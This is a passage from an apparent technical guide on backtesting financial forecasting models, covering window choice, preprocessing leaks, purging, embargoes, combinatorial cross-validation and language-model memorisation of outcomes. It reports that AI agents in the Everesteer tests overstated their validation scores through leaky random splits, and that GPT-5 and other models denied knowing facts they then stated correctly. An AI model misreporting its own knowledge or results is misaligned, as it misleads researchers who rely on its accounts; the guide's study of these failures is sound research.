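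The choice between an expanding and a rolling window sometimes hardly matters. *Continuous Timing Signals for Growth-Defensive Style Allocation* (2026) compared the two for a strategy that shifts between growth and defensive stocks. From June 2018 to May 2026, the Sharpe ratio was 0.96 with the expanding window and 0.93 with a 252-day rolling window. The short window may have reacted more to noise, as the paper suggests, but a gap of 0.03 over eight years is too small to need an explanation.

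Refitting the example's model monthly instead of yearly would keep it more up to date but require 192 final fits instead of 16. The extra fits would probably help little if most inputs come from annual accounts, and more if the model relies on recent prices.

### Window choices can flatter the result

There is no obviously correct way to make these choices, so a researcher can try several combinations and report the best. For example, two window types, three starting lengths, three refit frequencies and two validation lengths give 36 backtests of the same model. Each is a proper walk-forward test, but the best result of the 36 is partly due to luck.

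Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, used simulations to measure how much searching over window sizes raises the false-positive rate. They generated samples of 200 observations in which neither of two models forecast better, then applied standard tests whose false-positive rate should be 5%. When they searched all window sizes from 30 to 170 and kept the most significant result, the rate was 17.5% to 25.3%. Searching only a handful of sizes pushed it above 13%. A longer history doesn't fix the problem, because the excess also appears in their large-sample calculations.

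The window is only one of many design choices. In *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns*, Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024) fitted more than 1,000 return-forecasting models that differed in algorithm, target, feature selection and training method. The spread in portfolio returns due to these choices was 59% larger than the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty from limited data. A confidence interval for one design leaves out this variation.

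Committing to one window length in advance removes the temptation to report whichever gives the best result, but the chosen length may be a poor one. Inoue and Rossi re-examined exchange-rate models that earlier researchers had tested with a window of 120 months. With that window, a model based on inflation and output significantly beat a forecast of no change only for Canada and the UK. Their test takes the strongest result across a wide range of windows and compares it with a threshold made stricter to account for the search. They found much more evidence of predictability, mostly at shorter windows. A researcher can also choose the window length on validation data, as Capponi and colleagues do, so that the choice uses no information from the test years.

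### Leaks through preprocessing

Walk-forward testing does not prevent look-ahead bias if the researcher prepares the data before splitting them. Many programs scale the inputs, fill the gaps and select features using the whole file before running the walk-forward test. The 2010 model then trains on inputs that depend on data up to 2025.

**Scaling.** Researchers often standardise an input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Using one full-sample mean and standard deviation for all stocks usually does little harm, because it applies the same shift and stretch to every value and preserves their order. A decision tree, which splits values at thresholds, makes nearly the same splits as it would on the unscaled data. Scaling each stock by its own full-sample mean and standard deviation is more dangerous. Suppose a company was worth $10 billion in 2010 and $200 billion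 in 2025. Its 2010 size looks very low against its average for the whole period, which leaks its later growth into the model's 2010 input.

Imputing a missing value from the next available one copies future data into the past. Interpolating between the values on either side also uses future data, but this is harder to notice. Gu and colleagues filled each gap with that month's median across stocks, and replaced each characteristic with the stock's rank on it that month. Both steps use only data from the same month, so neither can leak data across the windows.

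**Selecting features.** This is usually the worst of the three because it uses the returns themselves. For example, a researcher might test 1,000 independent signals over 26 years, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and keep the best 50. Each measured ratio has a standard error of about 1/√26, or 0.20, so the best 50 will average about two standard errors above zero, or 0.4. An equal mix of those 50 has a ratio √50 times as high, about 2.9. Because the selection used returns from the test years, the mix should show about the same ratio in a walk-forward test of 2010–2025, even if every model in that test trains only on earlier years. Real signals are correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

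Medical researchers know this problem well from studies that choose genes using the full data set and then test a classifier. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leaks, cites 2002 work on such studies and a 2022 result that preprocessing can bias a validation score even when it doesn't use the outcomes. Giving a 2010 model predictors that researchers first published in 2015 is the same mistake, made in the choice of predictors rather than in the code.

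To find out how much individual mistakes matter, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, changed one processing step at a time and kept the data, yearly walk-forward windows, models and trading rule the same. The strategies bought the top tenth of stocks in each model's ranking and paid costs of 5 bp. For US stocks from 2016 to 2024, with a 20-day forecast horizon, the annual Sharpe ratios were:

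| Model | Clean test | Change from full-sample scaling | Change from centred averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear, with a penalty) | 0.79 | 0.00 | +17.43 |
| Boosted trees | 0.78 | +0.04 | +17.00 |
| Neural network using links between stocks | 0.51 | +0.13 | +15.97 |
| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | 0.33 | +0.02 | +4.94 |
| Transformer | 0.08 | +0.11 | +6.11 |

A day's centred average includes the days after it, so it contains part of the return the model has to forecast. A single wrong option in a smoothing function can introduce this error. The resulting ratios are so absurd that most researchers would notice. Full-sample scaling had little effect in either the US or the Chinese data. The largest increase was 0.38, from −0.20 to 0.18 for a US transformer, but the ratios of other neural networks fell by up to 0.14, so some of these changes are probably chance differences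 between training runs.

Small leaks also matter more when a program searches over many models. Nikolopoulos points out that a search that keeps the best performer will tend to pick a version that contains a leak. The truncation audit catches these leaks only if the program does the preprocessing itself, so it misses the leak that occurs when someone selects features by hand using the full sample.

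### A recent study with a null result

*Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (Deep, Deep and Lamptey, 2025) tested a simple trading system on 100 US stocks from January 2015 to October 2024. The system used five types of hand-written rule, such as buying after heavy trading at a stable price. In each 252-day training window, a learning program recorded which types had made money. It then traded for the next 63 days, about a quarter, mostly following the types with the better record. The windows moved forward 63 days at a time, giving 34 test quarters. Orders decided at one day's close were filled at the next day's open, with trading costs deducted.

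The system earned 0.55% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.33, and made money in 14 of the 34 quarters. The result was not statistically significant (t = 0.96, p = 0.34). A strategy with no skill would show an average at least this far from zero about a third of the time.

The test had little chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result does not show that the rules are worthless. Deep and colleagues put that chance at about 12% and calculate that raising it to 80% would take about 540 quarters of data. Their figure appears to be the one for comparing two separate samples. By the formula given earlier, testing one strategy against zero would take about 72 years, or 290 quarters, which is still more than eight times as much data as they had.

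The true result may also be worse than the reported one. Deep and colleagues chose only stocks that traded continuously through 2024, and they acknowledge that this survivorship bias raises returns. There is little support for their explanation of the weak average, which is that the rules work in volatile markets and fail in calm ones. The difference between the calm and volatile periods was not significant (p = 0.12). Their quarterly averages of −0.16% for 16 calm quarters and 0.60% for 18 volatile ones also imply an overall average of 0.24%, but they report 0.14%.

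### Limits of the method

A walk-forward test uses historical events only in the order they happened. The example tests its models on the 2020 crash once, after training them on the 2008 crisis, so it can't show how they would have done if the events had come in another order. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026), following the researcher Marcos López de Prado, warns that a model can overfit the particular sequence. This is one argument for cross-validation, which the next section covers.

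The early models also have the least training data. In the example, step 4 trains the 2010 model on 10 years of data and the 2025 model on 25. The joined record therefore mixes weaker and stronger versions, and an investor may learn little about today's model from a poor result in 2010–2013. A rolling window makes the versions more comparable, but the later ones lose the extra data. With either window, the first 10 years are never tested, so the example's record leaves out the 2008 crisis, which a long-short investor would particularly want to see.

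The method also offers no protection once a researcher has looked at the test results, changed the model and run the test again. After enough rounds, the test years effectively become validation years, and a later section explains how to correct for this. One precaution is to hold back a final period. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham, 2026) requires a strategy to pass a walk-forward test before the researcher opens the final period, with no further tuning allowed. It also requires the researcher to report how many configurations were tried. For the example strategy, holding back 2023–2025 would leave 13 test years for development and three for the final check. At a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0, three years give an expected t-statistic of only about 1.7, so the final period could expose a badly overfitted strategy but could not confirm a good one.

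## Overlapping outcomes, purging and cross-validation

Each row in a training file has the date of its forecast, but a 20-day label is not known until 20 trading days later. The label for 1 March 2010 is the return from that day's close to the close on 29 March, and the label for 2 March runs from that day's close to the close on 30 March. The two labels share 19 of their 20 daily returns, those from 3 to 29 March.

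If daily returns are independent and equally volatile, 20-day return labels that start d trading days apart have a correlation of (20 − d)/20, because they share 20 − d of their 20 daily returns. The correlation is 0.95 for neighbouring days, 0.5 for days two weeks apart and zero from 20 trading days onwards. Splitting rows by date alone can therefore put nearly the same outcome in both the training and test sets.

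### How a random split leaks the outcome

Outside finance, researchers often test a model by k-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the rows into k equal groups, train on all but one group, test on the remaining one, and repeat until they have tested on every group. This works well for data such as unrelated photographs. But if they shuffle trading days into five groups, a test day has at least one of its two neighbours in the training data 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²).

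The leak also requires inputs that change slowly, as many financial inputs do. Between 1 and 2 March, a company's accounts usually stay the same and its return over the past year barely changes. A flexible model that has memorised the stock's outcome for 1 March will predict nearly the same outcome from the almost identical inputs on 2 March, and will be almost right without having learned anything about what moves stocks.

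Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, measured the effect on data with nothing to predict. Li generated 3,000 days of independent random returns, used 20-day labels, and took four moving averages of past returns as inputs. The model simply copied the label of the most similar training row. The true correlation between forecasts and outcomes was zero, but the tests gave these results:

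| Test | Measured correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Five random groups | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| Five consecutive blocks | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Five consecutive blocks with 20-day gaps | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Walk-forward with 20-day gaps | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Last 20% of the data, with a 20-day gap | 0.044 | 0.028 |

A correlation of 0.318 over 20-day periods corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 by the formula given earlier. Splitting the data into consecutive blocks removes nearly all the false skill even without gaps, because only rows within 19 days of a boundary overlap with training rows, and here those make up about 5% of the data. Li also deleted the training rows nearest to each test row. Deleting two days on each side cut the false correlation from 0.340 to 0.134, and deleting eight cut it to 0.023. Copying the nearest row exploits the leak directly, so a penalised linear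 regression would probably show much less false correlation.

### The Everesteer tests

AI agents made this mistake on real market data in tests by Everesteer, a Budapest company that runs a forecasting platform. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, gave the agents 178 inputs on futures contracts with all names and dates hidden. The agents had to forecast how the contracts would rank by volatility-adjusted return over 20 days. Four of Anthropic's Claude models each received ten prompts five times, for 200 runs in total. Most agents reported how well their forecasting models did on validation data they had set aside themselves. Everesteer then scored those forecasting models on four later periods of about a year each, whose outcomes the agents never saw. Both scores were rank correlations, which compare the forecast order of the contracts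 with the actual order.

In 28 runs the agent validated on randomly chosen days, and in 26 of these the validation score was more than 0.2 above the private score. That is a large error, since the private scores were mostly around 0.1. In the 115 runs that validated in date order, the median validation score was 0.009 below the private score. Three runs by the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, were exceptions, and their descriptions don't explain why. One prompt required consecutive blocks of days with a gap between training and validation data, and no run on that prompt overstated its score by more than 0.049.

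Everesteer didn't assign the validation methods at random, so other differences between the runs could affect the comparison. On prompts three to nine, Sonnet 5.5 chose random days in 18 of 35 runs, Opus 5.5 in five and Fable 5.1 in none. The prompt that required a gap also required ridge regression, which is worse at memorising single rows than the boosted trees most agents preferred, so ridge regression may account for some of the improvement. But an error this large in nearly every run with random days is hard to explain without the leak, and Li's simulation produces the same kind of error where no other cause exists.

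A leak in validation may also lead to a worse model. When the prompt asked for boosted trees trained on ranks, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 typically overstated their scores by 0.40 or more. Their median private scores were about 0.06, compared with 0.11 for the other two models. Leaky validation gives higher scores to settings that memorise rows, which could explain the difference, though Bencsik and colleagues did not test this.

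### Purging and the embargo

In a walk-forward test, a forecast made at the close of day s may train only on rows dated s−20 or earlier, because a trader would not yet have known the labels of later rows. For a forecast made at the close on Monday 4 January 2010, the last usable row is 3 December 2009. The label for 31 December isn't complete until 1 February. A program that calculates all its labels from the full price file will train on the rows after 3 December without any warning. The truncation audit catches this, because deleting the prices after 4 January leaves those labels blank.

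If the strategy trades a day after the forecast, as the corrected example does, its labels also end a day later and the last usable row is s−21. Everesteer's labels have the same delay, and the company left out 41 trading days between its training data and the first scored day. The training and validation windows also need a gap between them, or the validation score will favour settings that let the model memorise its training data.

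Suppose the example's yearly walk-forward test had no gaps, and the strategy returned an average of 1.8% each January, just after the refit, and about 0.75% in each other month. Adding the gaps lowers the January average to 0.8% and the annual gross return from 10% to 9%. Volatility stays at 10%, so the Sharpe ratio falls to 0.9. Unusually good results just after each refit are a useful sign of this leak, and a researcher can look for them without rerunning the test.

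Cross-validation needs more care because training data can lie on both sides of the test block. López de Prado (2017), in *The 7 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, lists leakage in cross-validation among seven common errors, and the standard remedy is also his. It combines purging, which removes training rows whose labels overlap in time with the test period, and an embargo, an extra gap after the test period before training data may resume:

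1. Record two dates for every row: the forecast date and the date its label ends.
2. Choose a test block of consecutive dates, covering all stocks. Its outcomes run from the day after its first forecast to the end of its last label.
3. Purge: delete every training row whose label includes a return from any of those days. With 20-day labels that start at the forecast day's close, this removes the 19 trading days before the block and the 19 after it.
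4. Embargo: delete the rows for the next h trading days after the purged ones.
5. Fit the preprocessing and the model on the rows that remain, then forecast the test block.

With 2010 as the test block, the earlier training data end on 3 December 2009 and the later training data start on 31 January 2011. A 20-day embargo delays that start to 1 March.

Purging isn't always enough, because inputs are calculated from past data. If the test block ends in December 2010, a 60-day average calculated in February 2011 still contains returns from it, and a burst of volatility can last for weeks. The embargo therefore excludes training rows for a period after the test block. It doesn't apply before the block, because the inputs of earlier rows contain no data from it.

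There is no agreed length for the gap between training and test data. Li suggests a total gap equal to the label's length plus two or three times the number of days the autocorrelation of the inputs and forecast errors takes to halve. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) deletes five days on each side of the test block because its inputs and labels are both computed from a window of past data.

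Walk-forward tests need no embargo because they don't train on data from after the test period, but a gap between the training and test windows can serve another purpose. Nguyen and colleagues leave one partly for strategies whose next trade depends on the positions they already hold, since those positions could otherwise carry over from training into the test.

### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

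A walk-forward test produces one record of returns. López de Prado designed combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV) to produce several from the same history:

1. Divide the history into N consecutive blocks.
2. Choose k blocks to hold out. There are C(N,k) ways to do this, where C(N,k) is the number of different sets of k blocks among the N.
3. For each choice, purge and embargo around the held-out blocks, train on the rest, and forecast the held-out blocks.
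4. Join the forecasts into complete paths, each containing one forecast of every block.

Each split produces forecasts for k blocks, so the C(N,k) splits produce k·C(N,k) block forecasts. These are divided equally among the N blocks, so each block is forecast (k/N)·C(N,k) times, which is also the number of complete paths. With N = 6 and k = 2, there are 15 splits and (2/6) × 15 = 5 paths.

For the example's 26 years of data, each block would last a little over four years. This table shows one way to put the five paths together. Each number is the other block held out when the model made that forecast:

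| Path | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

In path 3, for instance, the forecasts for block 1 come from a model trained on blocks 2, 3, 5 and 6.

The researcher gets five Sharpe ratios instead of one, and a wide spread among them means that the result depends heavily on which years the model trained on. The five paths are not independent tests, because they all forecast the same actual returns and their models share much of their training data. If the 2008 crisis suited this kind of strategy, it probably improved the results in every path. Treating the paths as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

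More paths can also mean less training data. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) divides its history into ten blocks and holds out eight at a time, with 21 days each for purging and the embargo. This gives 45 splits and 36 paths, but each model trains on only two blocks, about 3.5 years of data.

Purging removes little training data when labels are short. With six blocks of about 1,090 trading days, two of them held out, and 20-day labels, purging and a 20-day embargo remove at most 116 of about 4,370 training days, or under 3%. With 250-day labels, which span about a year, the same split and embargo could remove 1,036 days, nearly a quarter.

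### The dispute over training on later data

In 14 of those 15 splits, the model trains partly on data from after a test period. In path 3, a model trained on data up to 2025 forecasts returns at the start of the century. Researchers disagree about how useful such a result is.

Supporters of combinatorial cross-validation argue that a walk-forward test depends too much on one sequence of events. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) uses it for this reason, to train and test under more market situations.

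In Everesteer's tests, practice scores were misleading even though the practice year came after the training data, as it should in a walk-forward test. Bencsik and colleagues also scored each model on this year, which fell between the training data and four private periods and happened to run against the patterns in the training data. Of the valid runs, 96% scored below zero on the practice year, yet 98% scored above zero in all four private periods. In related experiments with virtual money, eight agents saw their practice scores and bet on reversed forecasts, and 24 of the 25 reversed bets lost.

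Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show mathematically that even ordinary k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own past values, as long as the errors are uncorrelated. Roughly speaking, if the past values capture all the dependence in the series, one day's error doesn't help predict the next day's, so training on neighbouring rows leaks little information about the test row. In their tests, k-fold cross-validation did well compared with testing on later data.

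This result does not cover the example strategy, because the strategy's inputs include company accounts as well as past returns, and its overlapping labels make forecast errors correlated however good the model is. In the documentation for software that implements the method, Caceres and Hyndman warn that cross-validation can understate the true error when the errors are correlated, and tell users to discard the result in that case. *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, shows that choosing models by cross-validation is generally biased even under conditions that many researchers had considered safe.

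A 2024 simulation study by Arian, Norouzi and Seco provides better support for CPCV. It compared testing methods on synthetic data, where the researcher controls how much real skill there is to find. According to Deep and colleagues' summary, CPCV was better at limiting the risk of overfitting, though walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic trading simulations. The comparison is valuable because the true level of skill is unknown in real markets. But its ranking of the methods applies only to the kinds of market simulated, and real markets may change in ways the simulation leaves out.

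Opponents point out that no trader could have run these models. A model trained on 2009–2025 and used to forecast 2008 has already learned which kinds of company did well in the recovery and which published patterns later faded. Purging doesn't remove this information, because it comes from whole years of data rather than from overlapping labels. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* acknowledges that its purged test sometimes uses data from before the training period. It also reports a second test that trains on the earlier part of the sample and tests on the later part.

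### What each method gives up

Li shows that some compromise is unavoidable. Ideally, every model would train on most of the data, the test periods would cover most of the history, and training data would always come before test data. Let a be the smallest share of the sample that any model trains on, and c the share that the test periods cover. If training data always come first, then

a + c ≤ 1.

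To prove this, suppose the earliest test date lies a fraction p of the way through the sample. No test date comes before it, so c is at most 1 − p. The model tested on that date can train only on earlier data, so a is at most p. Therefore a + c is at most 1. The example's walk-forward test trains its first model on 10 of 26 years and tests on the other 16, so it already reaches this limit, apart from the small gaps.

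A researcher can exceed the limit only by training on later data. Let f be the largest share of the sample that any model trains on from after its first test date. The limit then becomes a + c ≤ 1 + f. Five-fold cross-validation trains each model on 80% of the sample and tests on all of it across the folds (a = 0.8, c = 1), so f must be at least 0.8.

Walk-forward testing trains each model on only part of the data. The example's models train on an average of 17.5 years, so they will usually forecast a little worse than a model trained on all 26. Complex models tend to gain more from extra data, so a walk-forward comparison tends to favour simple ones.

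Cross-validation introduces leakage by training on data from after the test date, but Li proves that leakage from short-lived dependence changes the expected loss on that date by at most 2M·m(δ). Here M is the largest possible loss, δ is the number of days to the nearest later training row, and m(δ) measures how strongly the data up to the test date are related to data at least δ days later. The amount of later training data doesn't affect this bound. If the relationship fades within weeks, a modest gap makes the leakage negligible. This is the best argument for purging, and the random-return simulation supports it.

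The bound doesn't cover lasting changes in the market. A model trained on later years has seen conditions that a trader at the time had not, and no gap of a few weeks can undo that. In Li's account, cross-validation can tell a researcher whether a type of model could have fitted an era, while only a test in date order can tell whether someone could have made the money at the time. The choice of test therefore depends on the question:

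| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Would this procedure have made money at the time? | Walk-forward with gaps |
| Which settings should the model use? | Purged cross-validation within the training data |
| How much does the result depend on the training years? | CPCV |
| How does this type of model behave in a crisis that came too early for the walk-forward test? | Purged cross-validation or CPCV, with the result not treated as achievable profit |

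Researchers can also combine the two methods. Li recommends purged cross-validation for choosing settings, followed by a test in date order on data that played no part in the choice. In the example's first fit, the researcher could replace the single validation window of 2008–2009 with purged cross-validation across 2000–2009. Some models would train on 2008 and test on 2003, but a trader could have done the same in January 2010, when all ten years were in the past. The settings would then depend less on two unusual crisis years. If the market had changed a lot since 2000, though, the older years could lead the researcher to choose settings that no longer suited it.

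## Detecting whether a language model already knows the outcome

Purging and gaps control which rows a researcher's own model trains on, but they can't remove test-period text from what someone else's model has already learned. Large language models learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, none of it from after a date called the training cutoff. Researchers show these models old headlines and ask whether each company's share price will rise. If a headline dates from 2020 and the cutoff is in 2023, the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) may already encode whether the price rose.

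On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. The next day, its shares traded up by roughly 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025, revised June 2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan asked Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B whether Kodak's stock closed up or down on 29 July 2020, giving it the company's name, ticker and date but no headline. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If a researcher shows this model the loan headline in a backtest and it answers "good news", the researcher can't tell whether the answer is based on the headline or on a memorized result.

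A language model backtest can date every input correctly and pass the truncation audit but still have look-ahead bias. The forecast is f(x(t); θ(T)), where x(t) is the input known on date t and θ(T) is the set of parameters fitted to text up to the cutoff T. Avoiding look-ahead bias requires T to be no later than t, as well as a correctly dated x(t). When T is later than t, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, call the result look-ahead bias "in the function rather than the data".

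Look-ahead bias also affects tasks that don't look like forecasts. A model trained on text up to 2007 might rate a housing article from that year as optimistic, while one also trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis might rate it as negative. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. By this test, extracting a company's name is safe, but hindsight could change which risks in the company's report seem important.

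### Memorised economic data

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, for past economic figures without giving it any data. For 1990 to September 2023, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the US unemployment rate and 0.15 for quarterly GDP growth. After the cutoff, the average errors were 0.26 and 0.95. The model also reproduced stock index levels, and its recall of stock prices was most accurate for prominent companies and recent years.

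Recall can also be approximate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested several models on 100 past events from Kalshi, a prediction market. In one case, a model recalled which song had reached the top of the US chart but not exactly when. Recall was most reliable for entertainment and poor for politics and the weather.

A failed recall test does not prove that the model has no memory of an outcome, since another prompt might retrieve it. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) fitted a linear model to a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The linear model's estimates of economic statistics were often more accurate than the language model's written answers. Some of those estimates may come from general knowledge of similar places rather than stored figures, but either way the hidden states contained information missing from the written answers.

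Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that a researcher cannot tell from a model's answers alone what it would have forecast without the later text. A correct answer might come from skill or recall, and a wrong one might be a real forecasting error or an imitation of what people believed at the time. The researcher therefore needs a separate measure of which outcomes the model is likely to remember.

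### Lookahead Propensity

Gao and colleagues propose such a measure, called Lookahead Propensity (LAP), and use it to test whether memory affects a forecast:

1. For each headline, ask the model whether the company's stock closed up or down on the next trading day. Give only the name, ticker and date, and allow the answers "up", "down" and "unknown".
2. Read the probability the model assigns to each of the three words before it outputs one.
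3. Calculate LAP = P(up) + P(down).
4. In a separate prompt, show the model the headline and record its forecast S as +1 for good news, 0 for neutral or −1 for bad.
5. Test whether S predicts returns better when LAP is high.

A LAP near 1 means that the model outputs a direction, whether or not that direction is correct, and a LAP near 0 means that it outputs "unknown".

The test assumes that the model's forecast equals μ + γ·L·ε. Here μ is the honest forecast, ε is the part of the return that nobody could have predicted, L is how strongly the model remembers this outcome, and γ is how much of that memory enters the forecast. If γ is zero, the model may remember the outcome without using it. With LAP standing in for L, the regression is

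next-day return = b·S + c·LAP + d·(S × LAP) + company and date effects + error.

A positive d means the headline forecast works better where the model appears to remember more. Gao and colleagues treat this as evidence that γ is positive.

The test used 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. On its own, a one-step rise in S predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. In the full regression, the effect of S was 0.141 points at a LAP of 0 and 0.303 points at a LAP of 1. A one-standard-deviation rise in LAP (0.415) therefore increased the effect by 0.067 points, about 32% of the original 0.21. The interaction between S and LAP was statistically significant (t = 3.64).

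Gao and colleagues also found that P(up) − P(down) predicted returns when the prompt contained no headline (t = 3.53), and only in the half of the sample with higher LAP. This is the best evidence of memorisation in the paper, because the prompt contained nothing else to base a forecast on.

The interaction is less conclusive. Widely covered news is easier to remember and probably moves prices more, so headline forecasts could look stronger on high-LAP days even without recall. The method assumes that LAP is unrelated to the size of unpredictable returns, but average LAP peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, a very volatile year. The interaction was no longer significant in 2024, after the model's stated cutoff of December 2023 (t = 1.06), but LAP was below 0.0001 for every headline that year, which left the regression almost no variation.

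The headline forecast itself did better in 2024. A one-step rise in S predicted an extra 0.44 points of return, about twice the earlier figure. The model therefore seems to have real skill at reading headlines, and recall may explain only part of its earlier success.

A second application used transcripts of companies' earnings calls to predict their capital spending two quarters later. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP raised the forecast's effect by about 12% (t = 2.01). This interaction again lost significance after the cutoff, but P(up) − P(down) still predicted spending (t = 2.98), although the model had no outcomes to recall. The regression had only three quarters of data, so it compared companies within an industry instead of each company with its own past. The recall probabilities may therefore partly reflect lasting differences between companies.

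One of the four tests in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a portfolio entirely from a model's memory of past currency returns, then uses that portfolio as a benchmark to control for contaminated signals. A strategy gets credit only for returns that the memory portfolio doesn't explain.

### Telling the model to ignore the future

Many researchers tell the model not to use any information from after the forecast date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore all information after 2010 and asked whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that cutoff and 98.0% for quarters after it. For quarters past the model's real training cutoff, accuracy fell to 40%.

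In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) check whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later knowledge, without comparing its forecasts with actual outcomes. In one prompt, dated 15 May 2005, they ask for the US central bank's interest rate a year ahead and forbid any knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the economic figures supplied. In a second version, they keep the figures and the ban but move the forecast date far beyond the model's release. A model that obeyed the ban should give the same forecasts in both cases, but none of the models tested did. The forecasts might also differ because a model treats the distant future as a different kind of economy, so failing the test doesn't show how much it recalled.

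Some models may fail because they are poor at handling dates. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) found that GPT-4.1 put five events in the right order in only 45% of trials, even though it knew the year of each. It never ordered 20 events correctly. GPT-5 made no mistakes at any list length when allowed more reasoning. Newer models may therefore understand an instruction about dates well, but understanding it doesn't remove what they know.

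Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested GPT-5 and three other large models on their benchmark, FinDendro. It contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic figures, month-end prices of 50 large companies and interest-rate decisions. For each number, the model chose among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. To measure knowledge, Qian and colleagues dropped numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, which left 1,340 controlled facts. Guessing would get about 27% of them right.

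In a separate question, each value came with a choice between a statement of knowing it and an admission of guessing. The researchers also asked for a prediction with and without an instruction to answer as of the end of the previous month. The arrows show the effect of adding that instruction:

| Model | Controlled facts correct | Claimed to know, when asked to recall | Claimed to know, when asked to predict | Accuracy of predictions |
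|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |

Telling the models to answer as of a past date changed how they labelled their answers but had almost no effect on accuracy. For example, when told to answer as of December 2020, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the correct price, $55.51, as a prediction.

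Discarding outcomes that a model claims to know doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can know outcomes it denies knowing. Among controlled facts from before its knowledge ran out, GPT-5 denied knowing 46%, yet it got 75% of those right. For later facts, it got 33% right. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 chose the right value 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. A model that knows two successive month-end prices can calculate the return between them.

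These four models predate the current frontier, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer ones. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four and also had the largest gap between its actual and self-reported knowledge. I expect stronger models to recall at least as much, but researchers should measure this for the model they use.

### Where Llama's knowledge ends

The two studies seem to disagree about Llama-3.3-70B. In Gao and colleagues' data, average LAP stays well above zero in every year up to the stated cutoff of December 2023, then drops to nearly zero. Qian and colleagues found that the model's factual accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before that cutoff.

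The main reason is probably that the studies measure different things. LAP is high whenever the model answers with a direction, even a wrong one, so it is closer to a measure of claimed knowledge than of actual knowledge. In FinDendro, Llama kept claiming to know facts until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. When asked directly, it gave December 2023 as its cutoff. The sudden drop in LAP may therefore partly show that the model has learned to answer "unknown" for dates after its stated cutoff.

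The facts differ too, because companies in Bloomberg headlines are by definition in the news, and a model may have memorized that a stock jumped on a given day but not its price at the end of the month. Testing whether P(up) − P(down) predicts returns from July 2021 to December 2023 alone could help settle the question. If it doesn't, high LAP in those years reflects confident guessing, which would add noise to LAP and probably make the interaction look weaker than it is.

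### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Another common check compares a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff and treats a drop as evidence of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this kind of check on five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, which an auditor would have mistaken for leakage.

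A language model's forecasts get worse with distance from its training cutoff even if it has memorised no outcomes, because its information becomes out of date. A model with a December 2023 cutoff has much more information about conditions in January 2024 than in 2026. Suppose its average squared error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. The difference could come from leakage or entirely from fresher information. Zhang and Stadie prove that testing more questions of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations. Equal scores don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either, since leakage could be hiding a difference in how well the model forecasts without it.

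They also work out how much a partial memory helps. Let h be the honest forecast, Y the outcome and w the share of the distance from h to Y that the memory covers:

- leaked forecast: (1 − w)·h + w·Y;
- remaining error: (1 − w)·(h − Y);
- reduction in squared error: (h − Y)²·[1 − (1 − w)²] = (h − Y)²·w(2 − w).

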